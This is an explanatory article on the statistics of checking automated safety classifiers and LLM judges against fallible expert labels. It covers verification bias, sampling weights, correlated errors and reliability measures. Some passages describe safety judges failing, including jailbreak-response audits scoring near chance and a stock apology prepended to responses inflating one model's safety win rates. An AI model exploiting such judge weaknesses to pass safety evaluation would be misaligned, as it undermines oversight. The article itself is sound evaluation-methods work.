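# Comparing Cheap Automated Safety Classifiers with Expert Labels When Both Contain Error

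## The two measures, the true state, and three questions a comparison can answer

Companies and researchers who build language models test them for safety by collecting responses to large sets of prompts and deciding whether each response is harmful. Careful human reading is slow and expensive, so an automated classifier makes most of these decisions. The classifier may be a keyword rule, a guard model (a model trained to flag unsafe text), or a general-purpose language model that judges responses against a written rubric. To check the classifier, evaluators ask experts to label a small part of the same material and then compare the two sets of labels. Experts also make mistakes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret and changes what it can show.

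Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chatbot responses, a classifier result for each, and expert labels for 400. Those 400 are the calibration set. Published calibration sets are often smaller. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave when a user disagrees with them, uses one expert's labels for 320 responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses one annotator's labels for 185.

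Each response in the calibration set has a *true state*, which is whether it is harmful under the laboratory's rubric, a *reference label*, which is the expert's judgment, and a *classifier result*. The laboratory can observe only the reference label and the classifier result. Many methods papers assume that the reference label matches the true state. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats the human evaluation as the truth and assumes that any human disagreement is either absent or already settled by some protocol. That is a reasonable starting point, but *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between expert interpreters of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in work on satellite images.

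### Sensitivity, specificity and the true rate

If someone could see the true state of all 10,000 responses, they could make this table (the numbers are invented).

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Classifier: harmless | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The *true rate* is the share of responses that are truly harmful, here 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. Medical writers call it prevalence. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that a measure marks as harmful, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless responses that a measure marks as harmless, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%. Experts have a sensitivity and a specificity, just as classifiers do.

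The laboratory sees only the right-hand column. It knows that the classifier flagged 12.5% of the responses, but it cannot tell from that figure that the true rate is 10%.

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the rubric and the material it classifies. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language-model judges unreliable at spotting problems in financial advice and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. Reports of these figures therefore need to describe both the rubric and the material.

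### What a disagreement shows

In one of the 400 responses, the chatbot answered a question about which cleaning products are dangerous together with a list and a warning. The classifier marked the response harmful and the expert marked it harmless. The classifier may have reacted to alarming words in an ordinary safety notice, or the expert may have skimmed and missed a last line that turned the notice into a recipe. The laboratory's file would contain the same two labels in either case, so the labels alone can't show which one is wrong.

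Collecting more disagreements does not show which measure is wrong. Suppose that in the calibration set both measures mark 30 responses as harmful, the classifier alone marks 20, the expert alone marks 21, and neither marks the other 329. If the experts never err, the true rate is 51 in 400 (12.8%), and the classifier has a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 94%. If the classifier never errs, the true rate is 12.5%, and the experts have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%. Both could also err. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the classifier has the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity given in the table, the experts have 90% and 96%, and the errors of the two are independent given the true state. The expected counts then round to the same four numbers, with the classifier wrong in about 24 of the 41 disagreements and the experts in about 17. Because the four counts fit all three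 cases, no agreement statistic computed from them can be used to tell which case holds.

Much of the disagreement between a test and its reference can come from errors in the reference. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes 200 imaginary people, half of them ill. The established test finds 80 of the 100 ill people and a new test finds 95, and neither raises a false alarm. Scored against the established test, the new one appears to raise 19 false alarms among the 120 people who tested negative, for a specificity of 84%. All 19 are ill people whom the established test missed.

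Having another person judge the disputed cases helps somewhat. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the task was to decide whether a cited passage supports a sentence. An independent human judge reassessed a random sample of the cases on which the original human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. The independent judge agreed with the original judge 31% of the time, with GPT-4o 51% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. This is decent evidence against assuming that the human was right by default, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, since the independent judge can also err.

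A judge and an expert do not always disagree more than two experts do. On one of its measures, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a kappa (an agreement score on which chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1) of 0.52 between judge and human, and 0.54 between two humans. Similarly, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), adding a language-model judge to a panel of clinicians changed the raters' reliability by only 0.01. Some disagreements were still extreme. In about a fifth of the 232 disagreements between judge and clinician, the judge chose "High Potential for Harm" where the clinician chose "Best Practice".

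### Kinds of error

What a laboratory can do about error depends on the kind of error it has. Numerical scores make the definitions easiest to state. Write *T* for the true score of a response and *R* for the score an expert gives it. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, begin with what statisticians call classical error, which in this notation is

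*R* = *T* + *e*,

where *e* averages zero, has the same spread at every level of *T*, and is unrelated to *T*. This is **random error**. A tired expert at the end of the day gives one response a 3 and its near-twin a 2, and is as often too high as too low. Averaging over many responses, or over repeated readings, makes such error shrink. (If tiredness instead makes the expert miss harm buried in long responses, the error leans one way and no longer counts as random.)

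**Systematic error** does lean. Keogh and White's version, in the same notation, is

*R* = *a* + *bT* + *e*,

where *a* shifts every score up or down and *b*, when it differs from 1, stretches or squeezes the scale. Suppose the laboratory's policy permits ordinary pharmacy information, but the experts' instructions tell them to mark any mention of a dose as harmful. Every expert who follows those instructions will be too severe, and in the same places. In EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, the European Food Safety Authority draws the line by size: systematic error would remain in an infinitely large study. Repetition does not expose it either. Keogh and White point out that repeated readings with the same instrument cannot reveal *a* or *b*, so a second expert with the same strict instructions mostly confirms the first.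 Classifiers have their own systematic errors. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* includes a keyword detector that marked fewer than 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, and running it on ten times as many responses would not have helped.

**Differential error** is error that varies with something under study. In epidemiology that is usually whether a person has the disease, and in safety work it is often which model wrote the output. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven judge models from 2023 and 2024 pick the safer response in pairs written by two models. They then repeated the test with a stock apology added to the start of every response from one of the two models and the rest of the text unchanged. The apology raised that model's win rate by 10 points or more with five of the judges and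 lowered it by 8 points with one.

For example, two chatbots might each have a true rate of 10%, and the classifier might have a specificity of 95% for both, but a sensitivity of 80% for the plain-spoken chatbot and 60% for the one that apologises. The classifier would then flag 12.5% of the plain-spoken chatbot's responses and 10.5% of the other's, and the laboratory would report a safety difference that does not exist. If the sensitivity were also the same for both, the flagged rates would be equal.

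*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often one widely used classifier matched human labels on responses to plain harmful requests, using samples balanced so that a coin flip would score 50%. The classifier matched the human label 45% of the time on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on responses from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The humans labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged, which probably lowers both figures and may have affected the gap between them.

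Two measures have **conditional independence** if, once the true state is fixed, knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. The classifier and experts will agree more often than chance across the whole set because both respond to real harm, so the assumption applies only among responses with the same true state. Take the 9,000 truly harmless responses, and suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them and experts, had they read them all, would wrongly flag 4%. Under conditional independence, both would be wrong on 5% of 4% of them, or 18 responses. Now suppose the experts wrongly flag responses with an alarming tone, such as a villain's speech in a short story that reads like a threat, and the same tone leads the classifier to flag them too. In the worst case, both would be wrong on the same 360 responses, and all 360 would be recorded as agreements.

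Hiding the classifier's label from the expert does not prevent the two from making the same errors. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) explain that when a model and a dentist read the same dental X-ray, both miss a lesion that the image does not show, even if neither has access to the other's answer. Experts and classifiers in safety work also nearly always read the same text. The effect can be large. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that finds 80% of cases appears to find 96% because its errors are correlated with those of the reference.

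The same doubt applies to agreement among automated judges. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), human reviewers checked a random sample of 100 cases on which two judge models had agreed, and overturned the models' verdict in 10. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for some types of request, several judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

### Scores and labels, outputs and averages

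Some measures give a number and others a yes or no, and evaluators often turn the number into a yes or no by applying a threshold. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the analysis counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. With that threshold, confusing a 4 with a 5 does not change the label, but confusing a 2 with a 3 does. A yes-or-no label for a truly harmful output can be wrong in only one direction, so its error depends on the true state and cannot be classical error in Keogh and White's sense. Methods built for noisy scores therefore need to be adapted before they are used on labels.

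It also matters whether the laboratory is comparing single outputs or averages per model. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their judges on identical material, they recorded both the share of individual verdicts that changed and the change in each model's overall win rate. The win rate can stay the same even when many verdicts change, for example when twenty flip one way and twenty flip the other. A classifier that is poor on single outputs may therefore still rank models well, provided its errors are mostly random. Even a classifier that makes few errors may rank models badly if those errors are concentrated on one model.

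### Three questions

With these distinctions in hand, a laboratory can ask at least three different things of its 400 double-labelled responses.

*What would an expert say about this output?* This **prediction** question arises when the laboratory is deciding which of the 9,600 unlabelled responses to send for human review. The target is the expert's label, mistakes included, rather than the true state. Ordinary regression of expert labels on classifier scores suits this task, even though its slope is a biased estimate of how the true scores relate. However, the answer depends on how common harmful responses are in the material. In the table above, 64% of flagged responses are truly harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses fell to 2% while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that figure would drop to 25%, and an expert reading the flagged responses would agree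 with the classifier far less often.

*How do the two scales correspond?* A laboratory faces this question of **correspondence** when it has been reporting expert scores from 1 to 5 and wants to switch to a classifier that scores from 0 to 1, while keeping the new results comparable with the old ones. It needs to know which classifier score is equivalent to an expert score of 4. Predictions can't provide this conversion, because predicting from one scale to the other and back doesn't return the original score. Suppose both measures are in standard-deviation units and their correlation is 0.6. If a response scores 2 units above average on the classifier, the best linear prediction of its expert score is 1.2 units above average. But if a response's expert score is 1.2 units above average, the best linear prediction of its classifier score is 0.72 units above average, not 2. A conversion between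 scales should give the same pairing in both directions, and finding it requires some knowledge of how noisy each measure is.

*What share of outputs is truly harmful?* This share is the **true rate**, and published safety figures are usually presented as answers to this question. Estimating it does not require a correct verdict on any particular response. The classifier in the table is wrong about more than a third of the responses it flags, but anyone who knew its sensitivity and specificity could calculate the true rate of 10% from the 12.5% of responses it flags. This is difficult in practice because the laboratory has to estimate both from expert labels that also contain errors.

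The word "truly" in that last question assumes that the rubric gives every response a definite answer, and rubrics differ. The rubric in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model shows an intent to comply, even when the instructions it gives would fail in practice. A rubric about real-world danger would count some of the same responses as harmless. Neither rubric is wrong, so a laboratory that compares a classifier built for one with experts trained on the other will record a difference in definition as systematic error.

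Narrower rubric wording helps raters agree. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses separate codes for different aspects of response quality, including whether the response gives a specific referral, such as a crisis line, and whether it names the danger the user has expressed. Agreement between raters was 0.82 for the referral, which a reader can mostly just look for in the text, and 0.64 for naming the danger, which takes judgment. When a rubric leaves two answers equally defensible, there is no true state and so no true rate to estimate, though the laboratory can still ask how its experts would label the response.

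## Choosing which outputs the experts label

The laboratory can afford 400 expert labels and has 10,000 responses to choose from. Its choice determines whether it can estimate the classifier's sensitivity, its specificity and the true rate, and some choices leave all of them out of reach however many labels it buys. Suppose for now that the experts never err. (If they do err, good sampling recovers the figures they would have produced by reading all 10,000 responses, mistakes included.)

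### Random, stratified and classifier-guided samples

In a *simple random sample*, every response has the same chance of reaching an expert, here 4%, so percentages in the sample estimate percentages in the whole set without adjustment. However, most of the labels go to harmless responses. With the true rate of 10% from the earlier example, only about 40 of the 400 labelled responses would be harmful. The laboratory would estimate the classifier's sensitivity from those 40, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 6 percentage points.

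For a *stratified sample*, the laboratory sorts the responses into groups called strata, for example by chatbot, topic or language, and then draws at random from each. It can sample some strata more heavily than others.

A *classifier-guided sample* uses the classifier's output to choose which responses the experts label. The laboratory might draw 200 of the 1,250 flagged responses and 200 of the 8,750 unflagged ones. Because 64% of the flagged responses are harmful, against 2.3% of the others, the experts would see more harmful responses than in a simple random sample of the same size. This is a valid stratified sample, with strata defined by the classifier's result, provided that every response had some chance of selection and the laboratory knows that chance.

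That chance is the response's *selection probability*. Dividing 1 by this probability gives the response's *sampling weight*, the number of responses it represents. In the 200-and-200 design, each labelled response represents 6.25 responses if it was flagged and 43.75 if it was not. The experts would find about 133 harmful responses among their 400, or 33%, but weighting brings the estimate back to 10%.

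Weighting can change an estimate substantially in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) studied language models that recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used a language-model judge to decide whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue. To check the judge, a human labelled a sample of 201 recommendations from a pool of 1,200, stratified by the judge's verdict. In the labelled sample, 64% of the items were in the catalogue, but weighting the sample to match the pool raised the estimate to 79%.

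The laboratory should record selection probabilities when it draws the sample, because often nobody can work them out later. If an engineer adds thirty responses that "looked interesting", their selection probabilities are unknown. These responses may help improve the rubric, but the laboratory should leave them out of the estimate.

### Verification bias

Many evaluations send experts only the outputs that the classifier flagged. This produces *verification bias*, which arises when the classifier's result affects which outputs receive a reference label and the analysis does not account for this selection.

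The classifier in the running example flags 800 harmful and 450 harmless responses. If the experts label all 1,250 of these and no others, the laboratory learns the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, which is 64% (800 of 1,250). It does not learn the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Because every labelled response was flagged, calculating them from these labels alone would give 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity for any classifier.

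*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what can be concluded from such labels alone. It is equivalent to calculating the results twice, filling in the unlabelled outputs first in the most favourable way and then in the least favourable way. If all 8,750 unflagged outputs are harmless, the true rate is 8% and the classifier's sensitivity is 100%. If all of them are harmful, the true rate is 95.5% and the sensitivity is 8%. The second case is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the unflagged outputs, and the 1,250 labels provide no evidence for that assumption.

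Now suppose that the experts also label a random tenth of the unflagged responses, 875 of them, and find 20 harmful.

| | Harmful, as counted | Harmless, as counted | Harmful, weighted | Harmless, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (weight 1) | 800 | 450 | 800 | 450 |
| Unflagged (weight 10) | 20 | 855 | 200 | 8,550 |
| Total | 820 | 1,305 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The unweighted counts give a sensitivity of 800 in 820, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 855 in 1,305, or 65.5%. The weighted counts give the correct values, 80% and 95%. Without the weights, the laboratory would conclude that its classifier catches nearly every harmful response but raises far too many false alarms, when it actually misses a fifth of the harmful responses and rarely flags a harmless one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where doctors often order the definitive test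 only for patients whose first test was positive, which makes the estimated sensitivity too high and the estimated specificity too low.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*. It combines two things the laboratory can estimate without bias. One is the share of all responses that the classifier flags, which needs no expert labels. The other is the share of harmful responses within each group, flagged and unflagged, which comes from the labels. Write *F* for flagged, *U* for unflagged and *H* for harmful. Then

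sensitivity = P(*F*) P(*H* | *F*) / [P(*F*) P(*H* | *F*) + P(*U*) P(*H* | *U*)].

In the example P(*F*) is 0.125 and P(*H* | *F*) is 0.64, which multiply to 0.08. P(*U*) is 0.875 and P(*H* | *U*) is 20/875, which multiply to 0.02. Sensitivity is therefore 0.08/0.10, or 80%. Specificity works the same way with harmless in place of harmful:

specificity = P(*U*) [1 − P(*H* | *U*)] / {P(*U*) [1 − P(*H* | *U*)] + P(*F*) [1 − P(*H* | *F*)]},

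which is 0.855/0.900, or 95%.

This is the same calculation as weighting when the classifier answers only yes or no and each group has one sampling rate. The method also works with more groups. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* weights each combination of results from two tests. For one combination, doctors had verified 109 of 111 patients, so the paper multiplies each count for that combination by 111/109. A classifier that can also return "unsure" needs a third group, much as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* adds a row to the Begg and Greenes table for "suspect" results from a breast-cancer test.

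The correction depends on the assumption that statisticians call *missing at random*. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, take this to mean that the decision to verify depends on the test result, and that among cases with the same result, the verified ones represent the rest. Random selection within each group guarantees this, but the assumption usually fails when people choose which cases to verify. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if doctors also consider other information about the patient when making that choice, even the estimated share of ill people within each test result is biased. Suppose staff choose the 875 unflagged responses because something in them seemed worrying, and the experts find 60 harmful ones instead of 20. The correction would multiply 60 by ten and give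 a sensitivity of 57%.

Even with proper random selection, the estimate can depend on very few responses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans and 40 of 400 with normal scans have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if the biopsies find 2 cancers among those 40, and 87% if they find 1. Cronin and Vickers also reanalysed a published study of a cervical cancer test. The corrected sensitivity was 100% because doctors had found no missed cases, and one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

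The laboratory's design, which samples 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, has this weakness. The experts would find four or five harmful responses among the 200 unflagged ones on average, but by chance they could easily find two or eight. Finding two would give an estimated sensitivity of about 90%, and finding eight would give about 70%.

More expert labels help only if they cover the range of classifier scores. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, and a test with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then hid some of the true diagnoses, applied the correction for missing diagnoses, and repeated this 2,000 times. When about 500 diagnoses remained, spread fairly evenly over the range of test scores, 95% of the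 corrected AUCs fell between 0.68 and 0.82. When about 3,000 remained but almost none came from the bottom 40% of scores, that range widened to between 0.55 and 0.82.

### Dividing the labels, and stratifying by confidence

The best way to divide 400 expert labels between flagged and unflagged responses depends on what the laboratory wants to estimate. For precision alone, all of them should go to flagged responses. For the true rate of harmful responses, the best split is roughly 126 flagged and 274 unflagged, which gives a standard error of a little over 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample. For sensitivity, the best split is about 41 flagged and 359 unflagged, which is close to what a simple random sample would give. The unflagged group needs most of the labels because it is so large that a small error in its share of harmful responses greatly changes the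 estimated number of misses. This split is nearly the reverse of the common practice of reading the responses the classifier flagged.

These splits follow from a rule called Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. A stratum where nearly every output is harmless needs fewer labels for its size than one split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs. The laboratory can't know these standard deviations in advance, but it can estimate them from a pilot.

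A classifier or model that reports a confidence offers a finer way to form strata than a bare yes or no. In *confidence-stratified auditing*, Choi and colleagues sort outputs by the model's stated confidence, draw a random sample for human checking from each band, and weight each band's result by the band's share of all outputs:

estimated rate = Σ (share of outputs in band *j*) × (rate found in the sample from band *j*).

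The model's stated confidence can be badly wrong as a probability without harming the estimate, which uses the rate that humans find in each band, not the model's figure. For example, only half of the answers in the "90% confident" band might be correct. Confidence only needs to separate outputs with different rates. If it doesn't, sampling each band in proportion to its size still does about as well as simple random sampling.

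They tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, simulating the human checks by revealing a few answers at a time. The model, GPT-5.5, answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimate with 200 labels, over 5,000 repetitions.

| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equally among confidence bands | 4.56 |
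| In proportion to each band's size | 2.46 |
| By Neyman allocation, using the true answers | 2.41 |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional stratification with 200 labels was therefore about as accurate as 250 randomly chosen labels, a useful but modest saving. Equal division was much less accurate than no stratification. GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers high confidence, so equal division put most of the labels in sparsely filled bands and left few for the band that held nearly all the answers. Neyman allocation was only 0.05 points better than proportional division, and it requires facts that an evaluator won't have.

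The outputs in this test were exam answers. The same figures may not hold for safety data, where harmful outputs may be rare and may be among those the classifier most confidently labels "harmless". Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage version that can be used in practice, which uses a pilot of about ten labels per band to decide how to allocate the rest. Each pilot label then represents only its own output, and the second-stage sample represents the remaining outputs. Simply pooling the two sets of labels would bias the estimate, because the pilot results influenced the later sample sizes.

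### An audit that labelled only flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 audit of automated judges, concluded that judges used on adversarial attacks do little better than chance. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and gave them to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, both plainly and with four types of attack. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and humans labelled only those it scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired workers to label another 4,272. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges, Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the comparison by model and attack type, they balanced the classes so that each combination had as many harmful as harmless responses, which left 2,746 responses.

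On that balanced set, many of the accuracies were close to 50%, including the 45% and 58% already mentioned for HarmBench's classifier on plain requests. The judges did slightly worse on responses from smaller models. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of attack. The researchers also multiplied each reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. Several rates fell considerably, and in one comparison on the smallest model, this moved the top-ranked attack to last place.

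These accuracies do not describe the judges' performance on the full stream of responses. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% is right on 93.5% of the 10,000 responses. Suppose humans label only the responses flagged by another classifier with the same rates, which are 800 harmful and 450 harmless ones. If the two classifiers share many of their errors, the judge might correctly flag 680 of the 800 and wrongly flag 270 of the 450. On the labelled responses, its sensitivity would be 85%, its specificity 40%, and its accuracy after balancing the classes 62.5%. The judge would look not much better than chance because the filter had removed nearly all the harmless responses that are easy to recognise.

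The researchers used the filter because nearly all the unflagged responses were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them in bulk would have used up the budget on obvious cases. But labelling a few hundred of them, chosen at random and weighted, would have taken a small fraction of the 6,642 labels and allowed at least a rough estimate for the full stream.

The adjusted success rates have a related problem, since multiplying by precision can only lower a rate. In the running example, the classifier flags 12.5% of responses with a precision of 64%, so the adjusted rate is 8%, while the true rate is 10%. The missing 2% are harmful responses that the classifier did not flag. The audit gives good reason to think that false alarms inflate some published success rates, but how much missed harm offsets this inflation cannot be determined from its labels.

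The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The smaller number is probably a slip, since 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. More seriously, the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts give 22% and 78%. StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled responses is therefore 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are. The paper says that there were fewer responses at each step up the harmfulness scale, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages are swapped.

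*A Coin Flip for Safety* also scores each of its four judges on the responses that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of the balanced set, but on only 17% to 30% of these responses. The paper takes this as evidence that the judges fail on the same items, and so that adding more judges will not fix the problem. The practical warning is reasonable, but a shared tendency to label responses "harmful" could explain much of the pattern. If four judges each had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 30%, and were conditionally independent, then a response that three of them got wrong would almost always be harmless, and the fourth would be right only 31% of the time. The published figures are somewhat lower, so some items may well be hard for all the judges, but the drop alone is weak evidence against conditional independence.

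The researchers also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, where average accuracy reaches 70%. Average accuracy for all 100 requests is 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. The researchers chose the requests by accuracy and then measured accuracy on the same data, so part of the gain is due to chance and would not carry over to new responses.

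Deliberately unrepresentative samples can be useful if researchers disclose that they are unrepresentative. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses chosen to include extra cases on which automated judges disagreed. The paper warns that the shares of harmful and harmless labels do not estimate any success rate. The same caution applies to the judges' accuracies. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 responses, but those 132 come from a sample chosen to be difficult and exclude the 108 responses that the humans called ambiguous.

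### Covering every model and content type

A random sample can contain very few outputs from the group where the classifier does worst. Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2% of the films, 8% of the local businesses and 22% of the toys, so labeling only films would have missed the high error rate on toys. If the error rate may differ by model, language, topic or type of attack, the laboratory should stratify the sample by these factors and label some outputs from each stratum.

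The number of labels needed rises quickly. In the earlier example, the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% on the plain-spoken chatbot's responses and 60% on the apologetic one's. For that 20-point gap to be twice its standard error, the experts need to label about 40 truly harmful responses from each chatbot. With a true rate of 10% and simple random sampling, that takes 400 labels per chatbot, so one chatbot would use all the labels in the budget. Splitting 400 labels over four chatbots and five topics would leave 20 labels in each combination, about two of them for harmful responses. The laboratory is better off choosing in advance the one or two comparisons it intends to publish and using its labels on those. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did well in this respect, with at least 105 labels for every combination of model and attack.

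### Hiding the classifier's verdict

Experts who can see that the classifier marked a response harmful may become more likely to agree with it. This raises the classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity, although the classifier has not improved. The labelling form should therefore leave out the classifier's verdict and score. It should also leave out the name of the model that wrote the response, since experts may expect worse from some models. Experts who know that a batch contains only flagged responses also know the classifier's verdict on each one. Mixing flagged and unflagged responses in random order avoids this, which is another reason to label both.

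Ravikumar's labelling form showed the judge's verdict. In a later check, with the verdict hidden on 59 items, the new labels matched the old ones on 56. This is weak evidence that the verdict had little influence, because the later form also listed partly different catalogue entries for the labeller to compare, and all three changes involved entries that differed between the forms. With only 59 items, the check also had just a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. A laboratory that wants to measure the verdict's influence could show the verdict for a randomly chosen half of the responses and hide it for the other half. It would need about 140 responses in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 95% to 85%.

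The classifier can also influence the labels by determining what the experts see. In an earlier round of Ravikumar's study, the labeller chose from catalogue entries retrieved by the same matching program that was under test. When the program failed to find an item, the labeller could not find it either, so the program appeared to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels. The same problem arises in safety work when a form shows experts only the passage that the classifier highlighted, because the harmful instruction may be three paragraphs further down.

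Flagged and unflagged responses also need the same labelling procedure, even if it would be cheaper to send only the flagged ones to senior specialists and the rest to contractors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones will overstate both sensitivity and specificity. If contractors overlook harm in the unflagged responses, for instance, the classifier's misses count as correct decisions, and sampling weights cannot recover them.

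## Measuring how reliable the expert labels are

With careful sampling, the laboratory can estimate how its experts would have labeled all 10,000 responses. How close those labels are to the truth depends on how often the experts err, which the laboratory can't learn from a single label per response. It can learn something about the error rate by having two or more experts label the same responses.

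### Labelling the same responses twice

In *independent double labelling*, two experts label the same response without seeing each other's labels or discussing the case. The laboratory should pick these responses at random from the calibration set, because experts will disagree more often on responses chosen for their difficulty. It should also keep both original labels. The label experts agree on after settling a disagreement may be better than either original, but if the laboratory stores only that label, nobody can tell afterwards how often the experts differed.

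Asking one expert to relabel the same response a month later is easier to arrange, but it detects only lapses of attention and changes of mind, not misunderstandings of the rules.

An automated judge can score the same answer consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small judge models score 300 answers written by GPT-2, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and Llama-3-8B scored the answers 23 points higher on average than the humans did. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that language-model judges contradict their own earlier ratings, so a laboratory has to check whether its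 own classifier is repeatable.

### Scores: within-item variance and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, start from the classical model *R* = *T* + *e*, in which an expert's score is the true score plus random error. The *reliability ratio* is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)].

Suppose experts score harmfulness from 0 to 100, the true scores have a variance of 100, and the experts' errors have a variance of 25. The reliability of one expert's score is then 100/125, or 0.80. Analysts can use the same ratio to correct a fitted slope for attenuation, which is the slope's shrinkage towards zero.

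The laboratory can't observe *T*, but *T* is the same for two experts who score the same response, so the difference between their scores comes only from error. The variance of that difference is twice the error variance. The laboratory can therefore estimate Var(*e*), called the *within-item variance*, by squaring each difference, halving the result and averaging over all the double-labelled responses. With an error variance of 25, two experts' scores would typically differ by about 7 points.

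The true variance comes from the spread between responses. If the laboratory averages the two scores for each response, those averages should have a variance of 112.5, made up of the true variance of 100 and half the error variance. Subtracting 12.5 gives back the 100. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) puts the two parts together. With *k* labels per response, a within-item variance of *w* and a variance of the response averages of *m*,

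ICC = (*m* − *w*/*k*) / (*m* − *w*/*k* + *w*),

which here is (112.5 − 12.5)/(112.5 − 12.5 + 25), or 0.80 again.

Software offers several versions of the ICC, which can give quite different values. Suppose one of two experts scores every response 10 points lower than the other, on top of the random error. A *consistency* ICC ignores this constant gap and is still 0.80, while an *absolute agreement* ICC counts it as error and is 0.57. Consistency is enough if the same experts score every response and the laboratory only wants to rank the responses. The laboratory needs absolute agreement if it publishes average scores or if different experts score different chatbots.

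Reliability also depends on how much the responses' true scores vary. If the same experts, with the same error variance of 25, scored a batch of similar borderline responses whose true scores had a variance of only 25, their reliability would be 0.50. Reliability measured on a varied test set is therefore a poor guide to how well experts can distinguish borderline responses from one another.

### Averaging several experts

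Averaging the scores of *k* independent experts divides the error variance by *k*. With five experts, the error variance falls from 25 to 5 and the reliability rises to 100/105, or 0.952. The general rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, needs only the reliability *r* of one expert:

reliability of the average = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Two experts would reach 0.889, three 0.923 and ten 0.976, so most of the gain comes from the first few.

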